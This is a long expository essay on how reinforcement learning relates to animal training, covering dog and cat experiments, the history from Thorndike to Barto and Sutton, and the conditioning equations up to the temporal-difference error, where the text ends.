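# Reinforcement learning and animal training: shared origins, and how learning in brains differs

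## How animals and machines learn from reward: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take. The program tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use these methods in programs that play board games, control robots and answer questions in conversation. The name and part of the central idea come from experimental psychology, where Edward Thorndike, B. F. Skinner and others studied animals that received food for what they did. Animal trainers had known the idea of learning from reward for thousands of years, as the computing society ACM (2025) noted when it gave its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who began laying the foundations of reinforcement learning around 1980. Psychologists and computer scientists now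 share much of their vocabulary, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

### Teaching a dog to sit

In *Dogs' Body Language Relevant to Learning Achievement* (2014), Hasegawa, Ohtani and Ohta taught 46 dogs at a ranch in Osaka to sit for food. The kennel staff said none of the dogs had previously responded to a spoken "sit" or the usual hand signal. A handler let the dog sniff a piece of food in his hand, then moved his hand slowly up and over the dog's head. A dog that follows the food with its nose tends to sit, and when it sat, the handler gave it the food. He repeated this as often as he could for five minutes. After a three-minute rest, he made the same motion 20 times with no food in his hand, still giving a treat for every correct sit. Each dog went through nine such rounds over three days.

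Psychologists call this operant conditioning, or instrumental conditioning. The consequences of an action change how often the animal repeats it. The hand motion is the cue, sitting is the response, and the food is the reinforcer. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe reinforcement as an event that follows a response in the right way and makes the same response more probable in the same situation. By this definition, a biscuit is not a reinforcer if it leaves the dog's behaviour unchanged.

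The Osaka dogs that went through more rewarded repetitions also sat correctly more often in the tests. The rank correlation was 0.7, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. Operant conditioning predicts this, but keenness alone could explain some of the correlation, because the handler started the motion only when a dog was interested in his hand, so keen dogs got more practice.

Classical conditioning is learning that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. In the standard example, the physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome shortly before giving a dog food, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the sound. The dog got the food whether or not it salivated, whereas the dog in the sitting lesson had to sit to get its reward.

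Most real training involves both. While the Osaka dogs were learning to sit, they were presumably also learning that the handler's hand signaled food, and a dog might well have salivated at the sight of the hand whether or not it sat. Even in the laboratory, the two are not completely separate. For example, a rabbit can learn to shut its eye at a tone that precedes a puff of air. The experimenter delivers the puff either way, but it is less unpleasant on a closed eye, so the rabbit's response still has a consequence.

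### The same lesson as a reinforcement learning problem

A computer scientist would describe the sitting lesson as a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent is whatever learns and chooses, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. At each step the agent is in some situation, called a "state", and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates the loop with a bird looking for food. The bird can return to the field that had many worms yesterday or try a new one, and its choice determines both what it eats and where it will be when it next chooses.

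For the dog, one situation might be "hand at nose" and another "hand overhead". The actions might be to sit, jump, back away or wander off. The reward could be 1 when the dog earns a treat and 0 otherwise. The policy is the dog's rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually a set of probabilities. With a hand overhead, an untrained dog might sit one time in ten and a trained dog nine times in ten. In these terms, training has succeeded when the policy has changed in this way.

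Value is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a situation or an action, with later rewards usually counted for less. Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, distinguishes value from reward with the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to drinking. Similarly, the raised hand has value for the dog because a sit and a treat are likely to follow. How much value it has depends on the policy. If we ignore the short delay, a dog that sits one time in ten can expect a tenth of a treat from each raised hand, and a dog that sits nine times in ten can expect nine-tenths. Many algorithms estimate values and then favour the actions with the highest estimates, while others adjust the policy directly.

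A modeller has to decide what counts as reward, and the right choice isn't always obvious. In *The click is not the trick*, an experiment on clickers and other ways of rewarding dogs, a dog had to sit inside a marked zone for a required time. If it got up too early, it missed its reward, but the trainer still threw a treat into the neighbouring zone to get the dog out and start the next attempt. A modeller who scored 1 for every piece of food would be describing a different task, in which getting up early is also rewarded.

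A reward can strengthen a behavior only after the behavior has happened, which is a difficulty for anything that learns from reward. In the same experiment, the dogs had 25 minutes to enter the zone and sit for one second, and the researchers excluded any dog that did not. A program also has to try actions whose value is still unknown in order to discover good ones, and this means giving up the reward it could have had from actions already found to be good. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A common but crude solution is to have the program pick an action at random a small fraction of the time.

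### Evaluation and instruction

A treat is evaluative feedback, which shows how good an action was. Instructive feedback shows what the right action would have been. A dog that jumps at the raised hand and gets no treat learns something about jumping, but not that it should have sat.

Barto and Dietterich illustrate reinforcement learning with a person looking for mobile phone reception. The person walks around watching the signal strength, which shows how good the current spot is but not which direction leads to a better one. Finding the best spot means comparing it with others, so the person has to visit some worse ones. Looking up a name in a telephone directory is different because the reader recognises the right entry on sight and can stop there. The phone user also remembers the good spot and goes straight back to it for the next call. Barto and Dietterich consider this combination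 of search and long-term memory the core of reinforcement learning.

Supervised learning, the other main way of training programs, uses instructive feedback. A program learning to recognise printed characters receives many images, each labelled with the correct character, so the right answer is available whenever it makes a mistake. Sutton contrasted this with reinforcement learning in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a joint interview with Barto in Communications of the ACM: "We never tell the system, 'In this situation, do this.'" The system has to find out what to do from rewards and penalties. Hiding the right answers and giving more reward for smaller errors turns any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task, but Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do this because it only makes the task harder. They find no general way to turn a reinforcement learning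 task into a supervised one, because a record of the rewards for actions already tried does not identify the best action, which the learner may never have tried.

Actual lessons often mix the two kinds of feedback. A trainer who moves food back over a dog's head steers the dog's body into a sit, which is close to instruction. Hasegawa and colleagues tested with an empty hand partly because the food itself might have been prompting the dogs, and they wanted to know whether the motion alone was enough. Programs mix the two kinds as well. Haas mentions a system that reached superhuman play at the board game Go by first learning from human games, which is supervised learning, and then improving through reinforcement learning as it played against itself.

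### An event, a brain signal and a number

"Reward" can mean an event in the world, a signal in a brain, or a number in a program. In everyday speech it means the event, such as a dog getting a biscuit.

A neuroscientist may use "reward" to mean the activity inside an animal that accompanies events such as getting food, and this activity can occur when no food is present. Berns, Brooks and Spivak (2013), in *Replicability and Heterogeneity of Awake Unrestrained Canine fMRI Responses*, scanned the brains of 13 dogs while showing them two hand signals, one meaning that food was coming and the other that it was not. In 8 of the 13, the caudate, a region deep in the brain involved in reward learning, responded more strongly to the food signal. The response can also vary with who gives the signal. In *One pair of hands is not like another*, Cook, Spivak and Berns (2014) showed dogs signals from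 their own handler, from a stranger, and from pictures of hands on a screen. How the source affected the caudate response depended on how aggressive the dog's temperament was.

These scans track blood oxygen across a whole brain region, and Berns and colleagues found an average difference of 0.09%. The measurement is too coarse to show whether the activity represented reward, predicted value, or something like attention. Recordings from single neurons, especially those that release the chemical messenger dopamine, are more detailed.

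In a program, the reward is just a number. ACM defines it as "a signal provided to an agent related to the quality of its behavior". A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward, which doesn't require the programmer to assume that the program enjoys winning.

### Who decides what is rewarding

A trainer chooses the treat, when to give it and which sits earn it, but whether the treat is rewarding, and how much, depends on the dog's nervous system. Trainers and researchers have to find this out by watching what the dog will work for. In *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs*, dogs worked more for food than for leisure items. Even dogs that had seemed to like both equally were more motivated by their favourite food once they had to do more for each reward. Many dogs still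 worked more for a leisure item than for nothing, so leisure items were also reinforcers, though weaker ones. Hunger presumably matters too. Hasegawa and colleagues held their sessions in the afternoon, when the dogs had last eaten at eight in the morning, and the same treats might have been less effective after the evening meal.

A programmer does not have this problem, because she writes the rule that produces the reward number, and the learning algorithm takes that number as given. The program contains nothing that corresponds to a full stomach unless she adds it. Haas discusses what the researchers Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. No outside party awards points to an animal, as a video game does to a player. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must work out their value itself. Evolved mechanisms that convert sensations into pleasure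 may partly explain how. People may also set themselves goals and find progress toward them rewarding. Haas leaves the question open, and the entry on reinforcement learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise treats the nature of an animal's reward function as unsettled and often overlooked.

The formal theory of reinforcement learning draws the boundary of the agent somewhere inside the body. Muscles, sense organs and whatever computes reward all count as environment, since the learner cannot change them at will. The same mathematics then applies to dogs and programs. But a trainer cannot set the reward number directly, as a programmer can, because the events a trainer controls affect learning only after the dog's brain has evaluated them.

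### Three claims about animals and machines

People who compare reinforcement learning with animal training often treat three separate claims as one: that reinforcement learning descends from animal research, that brains run a similar algorithm, and that trained machines will behave like trained animals. ACM's award announcement makes the first two claims. It says that observations from psychology motivated Barto and Sutton, and that specific reinforcement learning algorithms offer the best explanations of many findings about dopamine. Both claims may be correct, but neither establishes the other, and neither is about how a trained program will behave.

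Reinforcement learning has roots in the study of animal learning, but it can still differ a good deal from how animals learn. Barto and Dietterich call the connection between the engineering and the details of animal learning "far from straightforward", because people who build learning systems care more about what can be computed than about copying animals. In their interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto and Sutton both allowed that one can view reinforcement learning as a collection of tools without treating it as a model of the mind.

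The claim about brains does not follow from the history either. Barto told the same interviewer that when he and Sutton were developing temporal-difference learning, an algorithm for predicting future reward, there were no data linking it to dopamine. That makes the later match more impressive, though not pure coincidence, since the algorithm drew on theories of animal learning. Brains also learn in other ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can mistake other processes, such as working memory, for reinforcement learning, because the algorithms are flexible enough to fit both.

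An animal and a machine that shared a learning rule would not necessarily behave alike. According to the same entry, one algorithm in one environment will produce extremely different behaviour if the situations, actions and rewards are defined differently. A dog's body, appetite and evolutionary history fix much of what it can do and what it finds worth doing, whereas a program has only what its designers and training data have supplied.

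Evidence on the claim about descent comes from dated papers and programs and from the mathematics the two fields share. Evidence on the claim about algorithms comes from brain recordings and experiments that alter brain activity. Evidence on the claim about behaviour comes from trainers' reports, laboratory studies of animal behaviour, and direct comparisons of animals with artificial agents, including today's language models.

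## The historical record: from puzzle boxes to learning programs

The written record linking animal research to reinforcement learning begins in June 1898, when Edward Thorndike published a study of how hungry cats, dogs and chicks learned to get out of boxes and pens. Engineers later built several machines that learned by trial and error, but then mostly turned to other work. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts returned to the principle Thorndike had drawn from his study and asked whether machines could learn the same way.

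### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

A typical box for a cat was about 50 centimetres long, 38 wide and 30 high. Thorndike shut a hungry cat inside, put food outside where the cat could see it, and timed how long the cat took to escape. In the easier boxes, the cat only had to claw or bite a wire loop to release a bolt. Other boxes had a lever, a wooden button that turned on a nail, or a thumb latch, and the hardest required three separate acts. If a cat did not escape in the time allowed, Thorndike removed it and did not feed it.

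Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything in reach until they hit the loop by accident. Cat number 12 took 160 seconds on its first trial with the loop, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. In the last eight of its 24 trials it took between 5 and 10 seconds.

Thorndike thought these curves were evidence against reasoning. A cat that had worked out how the door opened should have opened it promptly from then on, so its curve should have dropped suddenly and stayed down. Most curves fell gradually and unevenly. When a curve did drop at once, the act was very simple, and he thought a single success could have established it without any inference. One cat escaped from the thumb-latch box eleven times and then failed on its last three trials, which is hard to explain if it had understood the latch. The argument is weaker for some of the other boxes. In one, the string between the loop and the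 bolt ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so the cat had little to work out.

Thorndike also tried to teach the animals directly. Cats that watched another cat pull a string and escape learned no faster. He pressed the thumb latch with one cat's paw 141 times, feeding the cat after each escape, but it still could not open the door alone. He concluded that an animal had to produce a movement itself before a reward could strengthen it. The movement did not need any sensible connection with the result. When he opened the door each time a cat licked itself, the cat learned to lick itself. Over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head, and Thorndike admitted he did not know why.

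In 1911 Thorndike stated the general principle as the law of effect. Responses that bring satisfaction become more likely when the same situation recurs, and responses that bring discomfort become less likely. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Psychologists have debated and modified the law since, partly because reward and punishment turned out to have different effects. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, sees two operations in it. The animal searches by trying several actions, and it remembers by linking the successful one to the situation. Thorndike called this "learning by selecting and connecting". Barto considers both operations essential to reinforcement learning algorithms.

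Textbooks credit the puzzle-box experiment to Thorndike alone. Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, questions whether a student who had studied psychology for two years could have designed something with so many controls. William James taught Thorndike at Harvard, where his laboratory class repeated experiments by James Cattell, who had applied statistical methods to measuring sensation. Conway Lloyd Morgan, who had used the term "trial and error" for animal learning in 1894, lectured in Boston on habit and instinct in January 1896. Clark's evidence shows who was in contact more clearly than it shows where each idea came from.

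### Pavlov's word and Skinner's programme

Thorndike wrote that pleasure "stamped in" a successful movement, but the word "reinforcement" came later. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024), it first appeared in connection with learning in the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. The term therefore came from research on classical conditioning, in which the animal's actions do not affect whether food arrives, although it now names a way of learning from the consequences of actions.

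B. F. Skinner built his experimental methods on a form of the law of effect, rewarding rats for pressing levers and pigeons for pecking. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) describes how he taught rats to handle marbles and pigeons to play simple tunes on a four-key piano by rewarding them step by step. Skinner argued that operant conditioning was the building block of all behaviour, including human language. He also held that psychologists should study only what they could observe and measure, and should not explain behaviour by an "inner agent".

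Skinner's school lost influence from the late 1950s. Noam Chomsky attacked his 1957 book on language in a famous review, and psychologists became more interested in logic and symbolic thought. Biologists objected that species had evolved their own behaviours and inherited most of them. By the time computer scientists in Massachusetts took up animal learning, many psychologists considered it an old subject.

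### Early learning machines

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a machine design he called a "pleasure-pain system". The machine has a table that lists what to do in each configuration, but some entries are missing. When it reaches a configuration with no entry, it picks an action at random, writes it into the table tentatively, and carries it out. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them all permanent.

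Suppose such a machine is in a maze and has no entry for either of two junctions. It randomly turns left at the first and right at the second, and records both choices as tentative. A pain signal would then cancel both, and the machine would choose at random again next time. A pleasure signal would make both permanent, even if the left turn was a pointless detour before a good right turn. The machine could not then revise the detour, because pain cancels only tentative entries. Thorndike's cats, by contrast, gradually dropped their useless movements.

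The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics explains Turing's pleasure and pain as a numerical reward signal, as a modern program would represent them, but Turing's rule used only two kinds of event and no numbers. The institute also presents Theseus, a mechanical mouse built by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as Turing's idea put into practice, but gives no evidence that Shannon was working from Turing's design. Theseus found its way through a maze by trial and error in the early 1950s, and magnets and relays under the maze floor stored the directions that had worked. Thomas Ross had already built a maze-running machine in 1933.

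In 1954 two projects modelled learning more closely on the brain. In his doctoral thesis at Princeton, Marvin Minsky discussed computational models of reinforcement learning and described an analogue machine made of parts he called Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators, which were meant to resemble connections between neurons that change with experience. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a network that learned from reward. These projects used words such as "maze", "mouse", "pleasure" and "reinforcement", which suggests that their builders knew the animal research at least in outline.

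### How trial and error turned into error correction

Near the end of their 1954 paper, Farley and Clark hoped for "systems which effect classification and generalizations", and their next paper, in 1955, was entirely about classifying patterns. A network can learn to do that from labelled examples, without reward. According to Barto, this started a wider drift away from learning from reward. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, and the networks that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff built in 1960, learned by comparing their output with the correct output and reducing the difference.

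Many of the researchers apparently believed they were still studying trial and error. Widrow and Hoff compared their method to a boss who "continually seeks a better worker by trial and error experimentation". But their algorithm needed the right answer for each example, which Thorndike's cats never had. Barto partly blames the word "error" for the confusion. For Widrow and Hoff, an error was a measured distance from the right answer, but in "trial and error" the word only means that an attempt turned out badly. Whoever judges the attempt need not even see the action, just as a coach can tell that a throw was poor without knowing which of the thrower's neurons fired.

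Barto has a stake in this account, since his own work with Sutton looks more original if others had neglected the subject. But he relies on passages published decades earlier, which anyone can check. He also names exceptions to the neglect. Widrow returned to the problem in 1973 with a method he called "learning with a critic", and the Russian mathematician M. L. Tsetlin had studied simple reward-driven automata in the 1960s.

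Another exception was a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each position had its own box of beads, whose colours stood for the possible moves. Michie chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the matching box. After the game, he added or removed beads of the colours played, depending on the result. This was close to a physical version of the law of effect, and unlike Turing's design, it changed the odds gradually.

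Trial-and-error learning was also neglected because most artificial intelligence research was turning to logic and symbols, and researchers who considered it at all tended to regard it as a weak, general-purpose method.

### Klopf and the Massachusetts project

A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, thought learning research had lost something essential. In a 1972 report, and later in a book, he applied Thorndike's law to single cells, proposing that each neuron is a hedonist that changes its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. Excitatory inputs would count as rewards and inhibitory inputs as punishments.

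He also disagreed with the dominant view in the biology of his day, that living things aim for homeostasis, keeping quantities such as body temperature steady. Barto told Communications of the ACM that Klopf thought this was the wrong account of intelligence: "It's about maximizing, it's about improving". Barto recalled that Minsky had made a similar remark, that homeostatic systems are really good at doing nothing. Unlike a thermostat, which does nothing once the room is warm enough, a system that maximises keeps looking for something better.

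Reinforcement learning followed Klopf on this. Its programs are designed to increase their total reward, and the basic theory sets no level that counts as enough. The animal experiments do not clearly support him. Thorndike kept his cats in what he called "practically utter hunger" so that they would all be equally eager to get out, which suggests that a well-fed cat would not have worked as hard for more fish.

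Richard Sutton found Klopf's work in the Stanford library while reading beyond his psychology course. He wrote to Klopf and met him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. Klopf, disappointed that machine learning had become pattern recognition, had persuaded the Air Force to fund a project there to find out whether his hypothesis was new and worth pursuing. Barto was already working on the project as a postdoctoral researcher under Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli. Sutton arrived about a year after it began and became Barto's first PhD student.

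Barto remembers the hypothesis as "kind of a crazy idea", because people then treated neurons as logic gates. The senior professors left the two of them alone, and Barto had no teaching for five years. They spent part of that time reading the early history of machine learning, which is how they noticed the drift into error correction. They concluded that Klopf was right about the neglect of trial and error. Barto considers Klopf's claim about single neurons plausible, but says that the main discoveries about reward in the brain do not directly support it.

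Sutton told Crair that his psychology degree was his "secret weapon" and that he was "mining the psychological literature for animals". He took at least two ideas from that literature. The first was a learner that acts on its surroundings and discovers which actions bring reward, which he saw was missing from engineering. The second was the conditioned reinforcer, a signal that becomes rewarding because it has predicted reward. If food regularly follows a click, for example, an animal will eventually work for the click itself.

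Sutton and Barto used conditioned reinforcement to deal with delayed rewards. A player who loses a long game needs to know which of many moves was to blame, a difficulty that Minsky had named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. The basic idea of temporal-difference learning is that predictions of reward can themselves act as rewards, so a move that raises the predicted reward gets credit immediately rather than at the end of the game.

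In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that used it to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. They took the task from Michie and a colleague, who had set it for a learning program in 1968. The only feedback was a penalty when the program failed. One part, the actor, chose which way to push the cart. Another part, the critic, learned to predict the penalty, and the program used each change in that prediction to evaluate the actor's last push immediately.

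### Checkers and optimal control

Arthur Samuel had used much the same idea in a checkers program he described in 1959. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, using a formula based on features of the board. It then adjusted the formula so that the score of the current position would "look like that calculated for the terminal board positions" at the end of the most likely line of play. This moved an earlier estimate toward a later one. By playing against itself, the program became better than Samuel, though not as good as human experts.

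Samuel apparently took his inspiration from Shannon's suggestion that a chess program might improve by modifying its own scoring method, and he did not mention animal learning. Sutton and Barto started from conditioning and recognised the connection with Samuel only afterwards. Both routes led to a similar rule, so animal psychology was evidently not the only way to arrive at temporal-difference learning.

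The other root of modern reinforcement learning is optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible over time. In the 1950s the applied mathematician Richard Bellman developed a method for solving optimal control problems, which he called dynamic programming. He extended a nineteenth-century theory of Hamilton and Jacobi and did not draw on research with animals.

The method usually works backwards. To find the quickest way across a city, you start at the destination and write down the remaining travel time from each junction next to it. Then you move back one junction at a time. At each one, you add the travel time to each neighbour to the time already written down for that neighbour, and keep the smallest total. When you reach the starting point, you know the best route from every junction. Because you store and reuse each result, you don't have to examine every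 possible route separately.

Learning runs forwards, which is one reason people were slow to see the connection. Barto explains that a learner can get the same effect by repeating the sequence many times. Each pass moves the estimate for each situation toward the estimate for the next one, so information about the destination gradually spreads back to the start. Samuel's program already did something like this. Barto has found no sign that Samuel and Bellman knew of each other's work, and suspects that researchers in artificial intelligence and control engineering had too little contact.

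Dynamic programming requires a full description of how the system behaves, and it becomes impractical when the number of possible situations is enormous. The version of backgammon that Gerald Tesauro used for his program TD-Gammon has roughly 10^20 positions. Barto and his colleagues estimated that computers of the early 1990s would take over a thousand years to go through all of them once. TD-Gammon came close to the level of the best human players after more than a million games against itself, because it concentrated its computation on positions that came up in play.

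Chris Watkins fully joined the two lines of work in 1989 with an algorithm called Q-learning, though he had started from a different problem. On his web page *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls spending 1982 to 1985 as a graduate student at Cambridge, trying and failing to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He also writes there that Barto and Sutton "started the field". That seems fair for the modern subject, which they turned into a connected body of theory and set out in their 1998 textbook. Trial-and-error learning in machines was an older idea, which they and Klopf revived after others had tried it.

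### Skinner's share

The historical record does not support Crair's claim that the core concept of reinforcement learning was taken "directly from Skinner's school of psychology". Thorndike stated the principle long before Skinner, and the word "reinforcement" reached English with Pavlov. Barto quotes Thorndike's law in full in his 2019 account and never mentions Skinner. He and Sutton don't mention Skinner in their interview with Communications of the ACM either. Barto says there that temporal-difference learning is based on "animal learning theory, where predictors of reward act as reward themselves". Much of their early work on it modelled classical conditioning, which was Pavlov's subject. A program that chooses actions by consulting its stored predictions is also not much like Skinner's psychology, which avoided inner explanations.

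Skinner still deserves some of the credit. Crair reports that Sutton was reading about Skinner's experiments and similar ones in the 1970s, and quotes him as saying that reinforcement learning is "basically instrumental learning". Skinner called this operant conditioning, and he and his followers did much to develop the subject after Thorndike. It would be more accurate to say that reinforcement learning took the idea that learning depends on consequences from a tradition that Thorndike began and in which Skinner was a leading figure.

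In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) go further than Crair, arguing that engineers took the main approaches to artificial intelligence from psychology. In their view, reinforcement learning inherited behaviourism's disregard for how knowledge is organised inside the learner. Their evidence for this is mainly a list of parallels, such as the similarity between forming a habit and settling on a policy. Such parallels don't establish that one field's ideas came from the other, and the paper's history leaves out Bellman.

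The supposed inheritance is also doubtful, because many reinforcement learning programs learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that after a debate in the 1990s, he and his colleagues concluded that methods with and without a model should run side by side. He complained that people who hear "trial and error" assume it excludes reasoning.

### What the founders remember

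Much of what we know about the Massachusetts years comes from Barto and Sutton's own recollections some four decades later. They are the best witnesses to what they were reading and hoped to do, but are less reliable about influences they may have forgotten or never noticed. The 2025 interviews also followed a major prize, and Crair had reason to pick out the remarks about animals because he was writing an article about pigeons.

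In a memoir written near the end of his career, Thorndike said that a Professor Delabarre had directed his first laboratory course. Clark shows from William James's letters and an article published in 1897 that the teacher was Edgar Singer. Thorndike also seems to have misdated his move from English literature to psychology. Barto and Sutton's recollections may contain similar errors.

The published record supports the main point of Barto and Sutton's recollections, however. They published a model of classical conditioning in 1981, two years before the pole-balancing program, so they were already interested in animal learning by then. Their testimony cannot settle whether the field would have appeared without the animal research, but some of it probably would have. Samuel's work is one reason to think so. Another is that Ian Witten published a temporal-difference rule in 1977, as part of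 a controller for decision problems, and Barto and Sutton found his paper only in 1981, as they were finishing their own method.

### Trainers or experimenters?

Reinforcement learning took its ideas about animals from laboratory research. Barto and Sutton name psychologists, physiologists and engineers as their sources, but no working animal trainers. Sutton drew his material from the psychological literature, which included trainers' knowledge, if at all, only after a psychologist had tested it.

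Thorndike sent a questionnaire to fifteen animal trainers, and five replied. Two said that a cat or dog learns a trick more easily after watching another animal do it. Thorndike dismissed these replies as "mere opinions—not records of observed facts". The same two trainers said they would teach a cat to open a thumb latch by moving its paw for it, a method that had failed 141 times with one of Thorndike's own cats.

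The trainers did better when Thorndike asked how they would teach a horse to tap its hoof seven times. One said he would touch the foot with a whip to make the horse raise it, and reward the horse each time. That trainer was already using the law of effect. Thorndike's contribution was to time the learning, rule out some other explanations, and publish a general rule that Klopf could apply to a neuron and Sutton and Barto to a program.

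## The mathematics shared by conditioning theory and reinforcement learning

Thorndike's law of effect gives the direction in which a reward changes behaviour, but not the size of the change. Psychologists began writing equations for the size in the early 1950s. An early equation described how the probability of a single response changes. A later one covered several cues that predict the same event, and temporal-difference (TD) learning extended that equation to events that follow one another in time. Each step corrected a particular failure of the previous rule.

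### A fixed fraction of the remaining distance

In 1951 the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published a rule for how reward changes the probability of a response. If an animal makes a response with probability p and receives a reward, p moves a fixed fraction θ of the way toward 1:

p(new) = p + θ(1 − p)

Suppose a dog sits one time in ten when its trainer raises a hand, and θ is 0.2. The first rewarded sit raises p from 0.1 to 0.28, the second to 0.42 and the third to 0.54. The steps shrink because less distance to 1 remains each time. After an event that discourages the response, p moves toward 0 in the same way.

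According to Flood's *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952), an organism's next response probabilities depend only on its current ones, the response it has just made, and the event that followed. The rest of its history matters only through its effect on the current probabilities, p.

The order of events still matters. Suppose a reward moves p a fifth of the way to 1 and a failure moves it a fifth of the way to 0. An animal that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.48 after a reward then a failure, but at 0.52 after a failure then a reward, so the latest event counts most. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, noted that the order makes no difference only if both events push p toward the same limit or one of them has no effect. They applied the model to dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, rats running a T-shaped maze for a reward, and people learning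 words or choosing between two options.

Psychologists used the same arithmetic for classical conditioning, where the quantity that changes is V, the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome such as food. Each time the outcome follows the cue, V moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its maximum. In this version, what an animal learns about one cue does not depend on what it already knows about other cues.

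### Kamin's blocking experiment

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that how much an animal learns about a cue depends on what it has already learned about other cues presented with it. He trained rats with one cue until their conditioning levelled off, then added a second cue, so that the two came together before the same outcome. When he tested the second cue alone, the rats responded to it much less than rats that had skipped the first stage. Psychologists call this blocking, because learning about the first cue blocks learning about the second.

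If the first cue is a noise and the second is a light, the light comes before the outcome as often, and as closely in time, as it would for an animal that had never heard the noise. With a fraction of 0.3 and a maximum of 1, the older rule would put the light at 0.3 after one pairing, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three, whatever the rat had already learned about the noise. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, conclude that closeness in time is not enough for learning. The outcome also has to differ from what the animal predicts. In later experiments, rats did learn about the added cue if the experimenter made the outcome larger in the second stage.

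### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that produces blocking. After each trial, every cue that was present changes in strength by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and is 0 if no outcome arrives. ΣV is the animal's total prediction, the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The learning rate α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. Unlike the older rule, this one subtracts the summed strength, so all the cues on a trial share one prediction error. A cue that already predicts the outcome therefore leaves little error to change the strengths of the others.

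Suppose αβ is 0.3 for both cues, λ is 1, and the noise has already reached 0.95. When the light is added, the error is only 0.05. Each cue gains 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 on the first trial, which brings the total to 0.98. The next error is 0.02, and each cue gains 0.006. The two cues split the remaining 0.05 equally, so the light can gain at most 0.025, however long training continues. If both cues start at zero, each gains 0.3 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and each ends at 0.5. Prior training with the noise therefore cuts what the rat can learn about the light by a factor of 20.

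Under this rule, cues can also lose strength even when the outcome always follows them. If the noise and the light are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual outcome, the total prediction is 2 and the error is −1. Each cue falls to 0.7 after one trial and eventually to 0.5. Rescorla found this effect in animals in 1970, and psychologists call it overexpectation.

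Strengths can also become negative. If food follows the noise alone but never the noise and light together, the light gradually gains a negative strength that cancels the noise's. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned inhibitor, and Pavlov had already described the effect.

Engineers had been using the Rescorla-Wagner rule since 1960. Sutton and Barto noted in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987) that Widrow and Hoff used the same rule to train networks from labelled examples. Luzardo, Alonso and Mondragón (2017), in *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*, show how to derive it by finding the change in each V that reduces the squared error, (λ − ΣV)², fastest. The slope of the squared error with respect to the V of any cue present is −2(λ − ΣV), so a small step downhill changes each V in proportion to λ − ΣV, which is the Rescorla-Wagner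 rule.

Mathematically, this makes classical conditioning more like supervised learning than trial and error. An animal that predicts food soon finds out whether the food comes, so it gets the right answer without having to try different actions.

### Why trials are not enough

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single moment. It uses which cues were present and whether the outcome came, but not their order. It therefore does not account for second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a cue that was never paired with food. An experimenter first pairs a tone with food until the animal responds to the tone. The experimenter then presents a light before the tone, without food, and the animal comes to respond to the light as well.

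On these light-and-tone trials λ is 0, because there is no food. The tone has a strength of 1, so the error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.3 the light's strength falls from 0 to −0.3. Under the rule, the light therefore becomes an inhibitor, but the animal has actually learned to respond to it. Splitting the trial into two shorter trials, one for the light and one for the tone, doesn't fix this. The light then has a strength of 0 and no outcome, so its error is 0 and its strength doesn't change.

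The Rescorla-Wagner prediction is sometimes right, though. In *Computational Models of Classical Conditioning guest editors' introduction*, Alonso and Schmajuk (2012) list a finding that the number of light-and-tone pairings determines whether the light becomes a second-order cue or an inhibitor. They note that researchers have not yet shown this in a wide range of species and procedures.

### The temporal-difference error

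TD learning replaces associative strength with value, the total future reward that the learner expects. If the values are correct, the value of the present situation equals the reward received now plus the discounted value of the next situation, on average. The TD error, δ, measures how far a single step departs from this:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

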